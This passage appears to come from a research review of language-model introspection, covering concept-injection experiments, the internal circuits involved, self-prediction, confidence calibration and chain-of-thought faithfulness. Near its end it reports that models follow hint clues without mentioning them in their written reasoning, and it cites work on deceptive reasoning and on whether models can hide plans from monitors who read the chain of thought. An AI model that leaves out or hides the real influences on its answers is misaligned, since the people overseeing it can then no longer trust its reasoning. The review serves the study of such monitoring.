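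Lindsey says it is unclear how results from such an unnatural setting carry over to ordinary use, where nobody adds vectors to a model. A state that matters to a user, such as a doubt about a dosage, arises from the model's own processing of the text and may never seem anomalous to the model. A model could therefore detect every injected concept and still fail to notice that doubt.

More yes-or-no trials are unlikely to show whether the detector represents the model's processing or only reacts to it. Singh and colleagues ask for evidence about the model's internal organisation and cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* as a first step.

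## What happens inside the model when it reports a change

Scores on injection trials cannot establish whether a model monitors itself, so researchers have begun to trace, component by component, how an injected vector affects the model's answer.

### Swapping outputs between two runs

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information held at a single token. Both add their output to the residual stream.

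To test whether a component contributes to a report, researchers run the same prompt twice, once with an injection and once without, and record what each component puts out. They then repeat one run with selected outputs taken from the other, a technique called activation patching. Starting from the unaltered run, the replacement is

z′ = z(unaltered) + m · [z(injected) − z(unaltered)]

where z is a component's output and m is 1 for the components under test and 0 for the rest. If the model now reports an injection that never took place, those components are enough to produce the report. The reverse test puts unaltered values into the injected run. If the report disappears, it depended on those components. Unlike a probe, patching therefore shows whether the model uses the information. The method can miss a component whose work others duplicate, because replacing just one of them then changes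 little.

### From an injected vector to a "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar, Lindsey and others, applies such tests to Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. Gemma reported an injection in about 39 per cent of these runs and none of the unaltered ones. Disabling whole layers of attention hardly changed these rates. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 with its average from unaltered runs cut detection to 24.2 per cent. That MLP was also the only component whose output, when copied from injected runs into an unaltered run, significantly raised detection.

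An MLP's output mixes many signals. To separate them, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, substitute networks that reproduce an MLP's output from a large set of features. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of content. They selected the 200 features that most strongly pushed the model towards "No" over "Yes" and called them gates. Many of the gates also respond to ordinary text in which someone answers "no" to a question. The gates are typically most active when there is no injection, and a stronger injection suppresses them further, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it.

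When the researchers returned the gates to their uninjected values during injected trials, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the suppressed values into unaltered trials, the model falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1 per cent of them. The 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had almost no effect in either test. Gemma therefore seems to answer "No" by default, and an injection leads it to answer "Yes" mainly by removing that default.

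The gates respond to what the paper calls evidence carriers, which are features in earlier layers, mostly those just after the injection. Each carrier becomes more active as the model's state moves further in one direction. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections and changes of subject. Disabling all the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

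There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and disabling the highest-ranked ones lowered detection only modestly, so nobody can attribute detection to a small group of features. The main gate's activity also correlates only weakly (−0.228) with how often the model detects a given concept.

A tilt towards "yes" along a single direction does not fully explain how Gemma detects injected concepts. If all the detected vectors shared such a direction, reversing a vector would make a "yes" less likely. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detects and injected the difference between them, then its reverse. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, both versions triggered a detection. A single direction still accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in detection rates between concepts, so the tilt is part of the explanation.

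To study naming separately, Macar and colleagues started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, then let the model name the concept. Naming improved as they moved the injection to later layers, whereas detection was best when they injected the concept in the middle of the network. Resetting the gates to the values they have without an injection removed about three quarters of the detections but reduced correct naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. These results support Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that noticing a change and naming it depend on different processes.

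### What training contributes

The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B published a copy of the model from each stage of training, so researchers can use them to find out when the ability arises. After learning to predict text, OLMo went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies. It then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same request and makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

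Neither the base model nor the fine-tuned copy could tell injected trials from unaltered ones, and both raised many false alarms. At one setting, the fine-tuned copy reported injections 11.5 percentage points less often on injected trials than on unaltered ones. After direct preference optimization (DPO), false alarms fell to about zero, and the model reported injections 9.8 points more often on injected trials than on unaltered ones.

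Macar and colleagues then repeated the preference stage themselves with 5,000 pairs of replies. Standard DPO gave a difference of 14.4 points in the right direction. Shuffling which reply counted as better reduced the difference to 0.6 points, and training on the better replies alone gave −13.5 points. The comparison between replies evidently matters more than the content of the good ones. The ability survived the removal of any one subject area from the data, and each area alone was enough to produce it to some extent.

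The developers had not set out to teach introspection, so the ability is a by-product of learning to prefer some replies to others. It is less clear exactly what the model learns. The gates' characteristic response to injection is much weaker in Gemma's base model, which suggests that post-training builds the default "No". Injections mostly left denials on unrelated topics intact in the earlier controls, so the disruption of a learned habit of denial cannot entirely explain the results. The ability is also small. The official DPO copy of OLMo both detected and named the concept in just 3.5 per cent of injected trials.

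The role the model is playing also affects how accurately it reports changes. Gemma performed best in its usual chat format. With the roles reversed or removed, it detected fewer injections but still raised no false alarms. When the prompt presented the exchange as a story about an AI, it reported injections that hadn't happened. This is a reason to give less weight to what an assistant reports about itself while it is playing a character.

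### Default answers understate the capacity

Training a model to refuse requests appears to suppress its correct reports of injections, along with some false ones.

Macar and colleagues also tried to bring out the ability by training a bias vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to the output of one MLP in every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts to make Gemma name the concept when there was an injection and deny an injection when there was none. When they tested it on 100 other concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 54.7, still without false alarms.

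The training may have given the model a new ability through a mechanism made for the task, and Singh and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their own tests because of this possibility. The concern is weaker here than for most kinds of training. The bias vector is the same on every trial, so it carries no information about whether there was an injection, and the rest of the network must supply that. The vector also helped when the injection came at a later layer than the vector itself. However, with the vector in place, the model relied less on the gates and more on late-layer features, so the better performance does not come from exactly the same mechanism. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly makes the model more assertive in its reports.

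For someone who works with an unmodified model, an answer such as "I don't notice anything" is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

### One altered position in ten

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, by Jiahong Zou and colleagues, avoids two weaknesses in the Gemma study, which used transcoders that only approximate the network and needed another language model to grade free-form replies. Zou's team instead gave three models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and added a concept vector at one of them, or at none, without changing the text. The model had to answer with the altered token's label or "none".

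The researchers counted the allowed answer with the highest score at the first output token as the model's response. They used digits, letters and number words as labels, each in normal and shuffled order. The table gives the average percentage over these six settings, with the lowest and highest in brackets. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10 per cent in the first column.

| Model | Altered position correct | "None" correct in unaltered trials |
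|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 (44–65) | 89 (73–97) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 (27–72) | 63 (13–97) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66 (39–84) | 88 (50–100) |

These are favourable cases, because the team kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary round. Some results were also far below the averages. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of unaltered trials, so its reports of a change were almost worthless as evidence in that setup.

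Two controls make the successes more convincing. In the first, the team wrote the concept word into the list instead of injecting the concept, and the models did poorly at identifying its position. This is evidence against the possibility, raised by Hahami and colleagues' localisation test, that a model finds an injection only in the way it would find an odd word. In the second, the team injected random vectors of the same size, and accuracy fell below chance. If the models had been reacting only to the size of a disturbance, they would have located these vectors too.

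Zou and colleagues then searched the middle layers of each model for sets of 32 attention heads, about 3 to 4 per cent of all heads, whose outputs would switch reporting on or off. When they copied the outputs of these gate heads from an injected run into an unaltered one, the model reported a position more often. Copying outputs from an unaltered run into an injected one made it answer "none" more often.

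One or two attention heads in a later layer, which the paper calls router heads, help select the position. They draw information from the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected the heads' attention to a different candidate, the model most often named that candidate instead.

In another experiment, the team started from an unaltered run and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 per cent. In a separate test, injected outputs in the router heads did not fully restore position reports when the gate heads kept their unaltered values. So a model can have information about where a change occurred and still report no change.

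The word "gate" means different things in the two papers. Macar and colleagues' gates are MLP features in later layers that favour the answer "No" until an injection suppresses them. Zou and colleagues' gate heads are attention heads in the middle layers that influence whether the model reports a position at all. The findings on attention also seem to conflict, since it hardly mattered in the first study and is central to the second. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. To say which of ten tokens has changed, a model must use attention to carry information from that token to the place where it answers, because no other component can. Zou's team did not study how MLPs process the signal once it arrives.

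Their analysis also helps to explain why models locate some concepts better than others. An attention head gives each earlier token t a score

sₜ = kₜ · q / √d

where kₜ is a set of numbers computed from that token (its key), q is a similar set computed at the current position (the query), and d is their length. An injection changes the key. The score can then change a lot because the change in the key is large or because it lines up well with the query. Concepts that the models located well produced key changes only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as those from other concepts, but the part that lined up with the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. Whether a model reports a change thus depends partly on whether its heads can read that kind of change.

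### Which states a model can put into words

In injection studies, an experimenter adds a state to the model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked instead which of its own states a model can report. Lindsey supervised the project at Anthropic, which mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which give the effect that a small change in each input has on each output. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

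Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over 1,000 prompts, where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The result estimates how a change at that layer would typically affect what the model writes, now or later. It gives one direction in the activations for each word or part of a word in the vocabulary. The researchers call the states that a few such directions can make up the J-space.

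For each concept, the researchers split a vector of the kind used in injection experiments into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They then asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and tried to swap its choice for another. Swapping the J-space parts brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest at the same overall strength. The 5 per cent effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

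Part of this result follows from the method, since the lens picks out directions that lead to words. The less predictable findings were that the other 93 per cent contributed almost nothing, and that the model also uses the same directions in reasoning it doesn't write out. For example, when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model represents "spider" without writing it. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6.

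A small number of attention heads pass J-space content from one token to another. When the researchers disabled the 1 per cent of heads in the relevant layers that did this most strongly, Claude's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower the rate. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that in some parts of the network, J-space patterns have about a hundred times as many components reading from and writing to them as ordinary patterns do.

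Much of the information a model uses never passes through the J-space. Claude must track the length of lines to break text at the right width, but no number appears in the J-space while it does so. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there, and altering them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same alteration did not affect where Claude broke the line. In another test, the researchers put a French sentence into a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French, but it still noticed that the language changed partway through.

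That split resembles the one between naming an injected concept and detecting an injection, but the resemblance is only suggestive, because a foreign sentence is an anomaly in the text and not in the model's activations. The line-length result bears more directly on self-report. A model may answer accurately about a state by using a copy it makes in response to the question, while its behaviour depends on other information that the copy does not control.

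### Do the circuits represent the model's own states?

Unlike scores on injection trials, circuit studies show that a report can depend on a particular path inside the model. They also let researchers turn the report on or off without changing the injection, and they make it unlikely that a simple size threshold explains the position reports.

Singh and colleagues also want evidence of a second-order process that researchers can separate from the model's ordinary processing. They treat this separability as a testable sign of second-order representation, but not as part of its definition. Both circuit papers separate processes, but they separate detecting a change from naming it, or reporting a change from locating it. All of these processes could be part of ordinary processing that happens to be sensitive to irregular states.

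Zou and colleagues argue that this sensitivity is not a rival explanation, because detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if it meets Lindsey's criteria. One of those criteria is that the model does not translate the change directly into an answer. The gate heads are reasonable evidence that it doesn't, since the model can have the position available and still answer "none". But this meets only Lindsey's standard, not the stricter one. Recording the gates during Singh and colleagues' prompt-only trials would test whether the circuit responds to a distinction that the models' answers did not reflect.

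Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether J-space content is a higher-order representation or only a more accessible first-order one, since it mostly restates information in a form close to words and does not refer to another state. They did find possible exceptions. When they told Claude not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence, the concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials, and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the base model. Neither kind of word appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept.

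In another experiment, researchers wrote the start of Claude's answer, choosing an option Claude had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, yet in 88 per cent of cases Claude went on to argue for the option. If this is self-monitoring, a person reading only those answers would have seen no sign of it.

The failure words are the closest thing to an internal state about another internal state, because the copied text contains no trace of the unwanted thought. Gurnee and colleagues call this interpretation tentative, since the instruction to suppress a thought may bring up these words even if the suppression succeeds. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to remove the unwanted concept from the activations, keep the instruction and see whether the failure words disappear.

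## Comparing what models say about themselves with what they do

Circuit studies require a model's weights, and injection experiments require altering its activations. Other studies compare what a model says about itself with how it behaves. A correct report proves little if an outsider could have guessed it, so the more informative experiments test whether a predictor with only public information, such as a second model or a simple classifier, can do as well.

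### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of models to predict the behaviour of one member of the pair. The questions asked what a model would do if it received a given prompt, such as what the second character of its output would be, whether its number would be odd or even, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the prompt itself in a separate conversation to see what it did. They asked about a property of the output because a model could reproduce the output itself just by ignoring the words around the prompt.

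Before training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt it had not seen in that training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

"Looking Inward" compares how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well a second model does after training on the same number and mix of examples of that behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Because each model predicted itself better than the other did, a difference in general ability cannot explain the advantage. A lack of training data does not explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama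 levelled off at 35.2 per cent after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

In the most telling test, the researchers took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to hypothetical questions. This training also changed how the model answered other prompts. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour in 35.4 per cent of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7 per cent. If the model had memorised facts about itself in the first round of training, its predictions should have kept matching its old behaviour.

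Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently works out its answer and then reads off the property it was asked about. That would explain why the models could not beat the baseline when asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply. A model cannot compute a whole story before it produces its first word. Singh and colleagues do not count such silent simulation as second-order representation. Binder and colleagues concede that it also has little practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model would respond to a prompt can send it the prompt.

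### A rival that is almost the same model

Part of each model's advantage may come from differences between Llama and GPT-4o in their training data and in what they learn easily. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for how similar the models were to each other. They tested 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including nearly identical versions of the same OLMo model trained from different random starting points.

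They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways, using pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences:

Δdirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

For the second measure, they asked the model questions such as which sentence is better English, and computed its preference from the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". If a model's answers draw on its own sentence probabilities, the answers should follow those probabilities more closely than they follow its twin's probabilities.

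The models did well on both measures, their answers and their probabilities, so they had understood the questions. But the two measures were only weakly related. On the 294 pairs that best separated the models, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's answers predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they predicted its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would explain. The same was true when models chose the next word in Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

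This result conflicts with *Looking Inward* less than it seems to. Song and colleagues did not train their models to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before such training. "Which sentence is better English?" is also a question about English rather than about the model, and the right answer need not match the model's sentence probabilities, which depend partly on how common the words are. The experiment shows that linguists should not treat a model's stated judgements as a readout of its probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about questions that concern the model itself. Repeating Binder and colleagues' task with two nearly identical models, both trained to predict the same one of the pair, would show how much of a model's advantage in predicting itself comes from similarity alone.

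### Tendencies and weights that training put there

People who work with a model more often want to know why it chose something than what it would choose. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a tendency, such as preferring risky options or writing insecure code, and then asked them to describe themselves. The models could often name the tendency. One described the code it wrote as insecure, although its training examples showed insecure code without describing it that way.

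Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did the same with numbers. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary clients, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each client compared options on five attributes and preferred the option with the higher score:

score(o) = Σ ωᵢoᵢ

Here oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, for example ceiling height, and ωᵢ is the weight the client gives that attribute. The researchers drew the weights at random between −100 and +100, so a client was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and common sense could not predict which. The models saw 50 choices for each client but never the weights.

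After this training, the researchers used 50 new choices per client to estimate the weights that the models actually applied. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
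| Reports by the original model, without this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights, so a user would get a rough idea of what mattered to the model. The best published correlation for people is about 0.80. For the last row, the researchers trained the models to give correct reports for half of the clients and tested them on the other half. This training also improved reports about clients for whom the models had learned no weights, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. Common sense could have helped there, since it can shape both a model's choices and its descriptions of them.

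It is unclear whether such reports come from live monitoring or from stored facts. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training models on choices may also have taught them to describe those choices correctly without inspecting the decision. Stored associations could also explain the results of Betley and colleagues. Song and colleagues suggest that those models' pretraining text may already have linked unsafe code with statements about writing unsafe code.

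Researchers could test this by changing a model's activations, as in concept injection, to alter how it weights the attributes while it decides, and then asking it what weights it used. Its answer would change with the decision if it were a live report, but not if it were a stored description. A doctor may know that she tends to prescribe too many antibiotics without knowing whether that tendency affected today's prescription. Similarly, a model with only stored self-knowledge can warn a user about its habits but not about an unusual decision.

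### The dispute over sampling temperature

A model's sampling temperature, T, enters at the last step, when the system turns the score z for each possible token into a probability:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a low temperature, the system almost always picks the highest-scoring token. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so unlikely tokens appear more often. The system divides the scores by the temperature after the network has computed them, so the temperature doesn't affect the activations that produced those scores. The tokens already picked are the model's only evidence of the temperature.

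Comșa and Shanahan tested Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 at sampling temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. When they asked it to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it had none, and sometimes it answered as if the question were about body heat. It did better when they asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge the temperature from that. At the low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At the high setting, it wrote of "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains for love and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan give no success rate because they meant these as examples of what an introspective report could look like.

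In the paper with the thermometer example, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with more prompts and temperatures. The temperature a model reported tended to depend on the kind of sentence the user requested. A model asked to write a "crazy" sentence often reported a high temperature even when the setting was low. According to Aoki and colleagues' summary of the results, models asked for a factual sentence generally reported a low temperature at every setting. A model was also no better than other models at judging its own sentences.

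The two groups disagree more about the definition of introspection than about the facts, since Comșa and Shanahan never required that only the model could work out its temperature. The later experiment shows that a user's request can easily mislead the model. Under either definition, temperature is a poor test case for introspection in general because it acts outside the network. A model's failure to sense it is little evidence of whether the model can report a doubt or a plan that its activations represent.

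### Labels taken from the model's own activations

In neurofeedback, a person watches a readout of their own brain activity, often a circle that grows and shrinks, and tries to make the circle larger without being told what it measures. Li Ji-An and colleagues adapted this method to language models in a 2025 study, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. They recorded a model's activations while it read short first-person statements, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They used a probe trained to recognise wrongdoing to score each statement along one direction in the activations, then divided the scores into two groups to label the statements. The model then saw a series of labelled statements and had to label new ones. Because the labels came from the model's own activations, Ji-An and colleagues took its success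 as evidence that it could monitor them.

Singh and colleagues object that a label computed from the activations may still be guessable from the text. Here the label mostly matches whether the statement describes something wrong, which any reader can see. They therefore shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the activations, but one that no longer corresponded to right and wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

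Ji-An and colleagues had also based some labels on the directions along which the activations varied most, rather than on moral categories. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes it. The classifier did as well as the model, or better.

They reached the same conclusion about a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models had to predict how strongly their own processing favoured each of two conflicting beliefs. One was a fact the model knew, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and the other was a false claim in the prompt, such as that the capital is Rome. Llama 3 70B put the strength of the known fact in the correct category, out of three, 46 per cent of the time. A classifier given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" was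 right 50 per cent of the time. For the false claim, the model was right 54 per cent of the time and the classifier 55 per cent.

However, the test with shuffled labels would be hard even for a model with access to its activations, because the model has to find an arbitrary, meaningless direction from a limited number of examples. People could not report the activity of an arbitrary set of their neurons either. The low score is therefore poor evidence that Llama lacks access to its activations, but together with the classifier results it does show that success in the original task did not require such access.

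### Controlling a state that the text does not reveal

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control the value the probe measured, by writing a sentence that matched a given label. A model could do this by writing an obviously kind or unkind sentence. In another version, the researchers replaced the model's sentence with one of their own and still found an effect. Aoki and colleagues point out that the activations may have reflected the sentence the model was planning to write.

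In a stricter task, the model must give the same fixed sentence at every turn and try to maximise a score, without being told what earns points. The score comes from a probe applied to the model's activations while it produces the sentence. If p is the probability that the probe assigns to "positive", the score is 100p, rounded down. In other sessions, the score is either 100 minus that number, which rewards the opposite state, or random. Someone reading the conversation sees the same sentence repeated, with a number after each repetition, and cannot tell what the score measures.

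Aoki and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models in sessions of 50 turns, using three datasets on sentiment, moral acceptability and truth. They recorded activations at five depths in each network. At the middle layer, the sentiment readings became more positive over the session under all three kinds of feedback, including random scores, so a rise over time is not evidence of control.

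The main test was whether sessions that rewarded one state ended differently from sessions that rewarded its opposite. Half of the 120 comparisons used the probe's reading and half used the model's own answer to a question such as whether the sentence was positive or negative. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of them, but the pattern was uneven:

- Sentiment accounted for 24 significant results out of 40, and truth for 8 out of 40.
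- Qwen3-8B had 19 out of 30, while the larger Qwen3-32B had only 6 out of 30.

Even the significant effects were small. The probe's readings differed by less than half a standard deviation between the two kinds of session. Some of the effect may also be an ordinary reaction to the scores. When positive states are scored highly, a model that drifts towards a positive state receives high scores, and this praise could make its activations more positive still without any attempt at control.

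The probes were right only 73.1 per cent of the time on average, so the feedback was noisy, and Aoki and colleagues accept that failure on their task does not rule out the ability. Controlling a state is also different from detecting it, since people can notice that their heart is racing and be unable to slow it. In Lindsey's control experiment, Claude models raised the level of a concept in their activations, but the instruction named the concept. Aoki and colleagues' models had to discover what to change, which is harder, and the results give little reason to think the models could do so reliably.

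### Written reasoning as a self-report

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. A model processes this text while it produces its answer, so the text can help cause the answer. This makes a chain of thought a more credible account of how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterwards, but it can still leave out other things that affected the answer.

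To look for such omissions, researchers put the same question to a model with and without a clue that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C when the clue is present, the clue has probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the clue. Miles Turpin and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In both studies, models often followed a clue without acknowledging it and gave other reasons for their answers. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's clothing study similarly explained their choices without mentioning position.

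The model may have registered the clue's influence without writing it down, so an omission does not show that it lacked the information. Plunkett and colleagues note that studies of written reasoning usually measure what models mention unprompted, while their own experiments measure what models can report when asked.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict whether it would give in to pressure, for example by changing its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?". It was right 74.5 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 50 per cent, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5 per cent of the time. A model can thus learn how easily it gives in, but in this case it predicted this no better than another model did. A company that wants to know how often a hint or a challenge sways its assistant could do as well by measuring this from outside.

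Developers cannot safely fix the omissions by rewarding reasoning that looks complete. Plunkett and colleagues note a widespread view that training directly on the chain of thought could encourage models to write deceptive reasoning. They suggest using separate exercises to train models to describe their decision processes accurately. They hope this would also make the models' ordinary reasoning more faithful, but their experiments did not test whether it does.

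Work from 2026 is more encouraging about deliberate concealment. According to Aoki and colleagues' summary, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, found that reasoning models have less control over what appears in their chain of thought than over their final answers. A model with little such control would find it hard to keep a plan out of its chain of thought, so people who read the chain of thought to catch misconduct have some grounds for relying on it. Tomek Korbak and 40 co-authors called this kind of monitoring "a new and fragile opportunity" in the title of a 2025 paper.

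However, a model can leave out an influence without trying to hide it, and the hint experiments mostly concern omissions of this kind. An influence's presence in the reasoning is therefore better evidence than its absence. If an AI medical assistant writes that it is choosing a drug because the doctor seems to prefer it, the doctor should take that seriously. If it mentions only the patient's blood results, the doctor's preference may still have affected the choice.

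## How well language models judge their own chance of being right

Confidence is the internal state that people working with a model most often need to know, because it affects whether they act on an answer, check it or ask somebody else. It is also easier to test than a plan or a motive, since researchers can grade the answers and compare the grades with the model's confidence.

### Calibration and sensitivity

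A model's confidence can be good in one respect and bad in another. The usual measure of calibration, the match between confidence and the actual rate of being right, is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the answers by confidence, take the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

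ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its most common measure has the unwieldy name "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", or AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

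AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means perfect separation.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and gets 75 right, and gives another 100 at 60 per cent confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, and the groups are the same size, so the calibration error is 0.10. Sensitivity is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with each tie counted as half. The 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones make 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 75 × 45 = 3,375 of them, and 4,350 are ties, so sensitivity is (3,375 + 2,175) / 9,100, or about 0.61.

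If the model had given 75 and 55 per cent instead, its calibration error would have been zero and its sensitivity still 0.61. An engineer with a record of past answers can make that correction without changing the model. Sensitivity is harder to repair because the correction leaves the answers in the same order. A model that always gave 65 per cent would also be perfectly calibrated here, since 130 of the 200 answers are right, but its scores would not help a user decide which answers to check. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that poor calibration leads a user to misread the score, whereas a score with zero sensitivity contains no information about which answers are right.

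Sensitivity also depends on how good a model is at the task. Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, which expresses sensitivity in the same units as task performance, d′. Most studies of language models report AUROC without this correction, so a stronger model may score higher without monitoring itself better.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence score

The simplest way to find out how likely a model thinks it is to be right is to ask it for a number. According to van Duijn and colleagues, models that give one are mostly overconfident.

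Engineers can instead read the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses the average log-probability:

(1/L) · Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

where L is the number of tokens in the answer. A variant asks the model whether its answer is correct and reads the probability of "yes". Saurav Kadavath and colleagues used this variant in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), the paper that started much of this research. They also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before they attempted it.

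In repeated sampling, engineers ask the model the same question many times, group the replies by meaning and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If seven replies in ten mean "Paris", the confidence is 70 per cent. The last method uses an outside detector, usually a probe trained to predict whether an answer will be right.

Of these methods, only asking the model for its confidence produces a self-report. Token probabilities are a by-product of writing the answer, and they can indicate uncertainty that the model has not noticed. Anyone who can send the model questions can measure its behaviour by repeated sampling. With a probe, the engineers' program, rather than the model, detects the uncertainty.

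Different methods of measuring a model's confidence can give considerably different results. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared them on long research tasks, in which a model searches the web over many steps, using five open-weight models and three sets of questions. The confidence the models stated at the end of a task had an average AUROC of 0.85, higher than every measure based on token probabilities in all 15 combinations of model and question set. For two of the models, the researchers also ran each task eight times and measured how far the answers agreed. Stated confidence did better than agreement on the two web-browsing sets, but worse on a set of expert-level exam questions.

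### Where the stated number comes from

A model's stated confidence counts as detection of its own state only if it depends on that state. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced this dependence in Google's Gemma 3 27B, mainly on trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating, in that order. Gemma's processing at the line break could not be influenced by the request, because the request came later in the prompt.

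The rating nevertheless depended on the activations at that line break. Shifting them towards high or low confidence moved the rating in the same direction, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the point where Gemma gave its rating, the same shift had the most effect at layers 30 to 35. When the researchers copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Gemma apparently evaluated the answer as soon as it was complete and retrieved that evaluation when asked for a rating.

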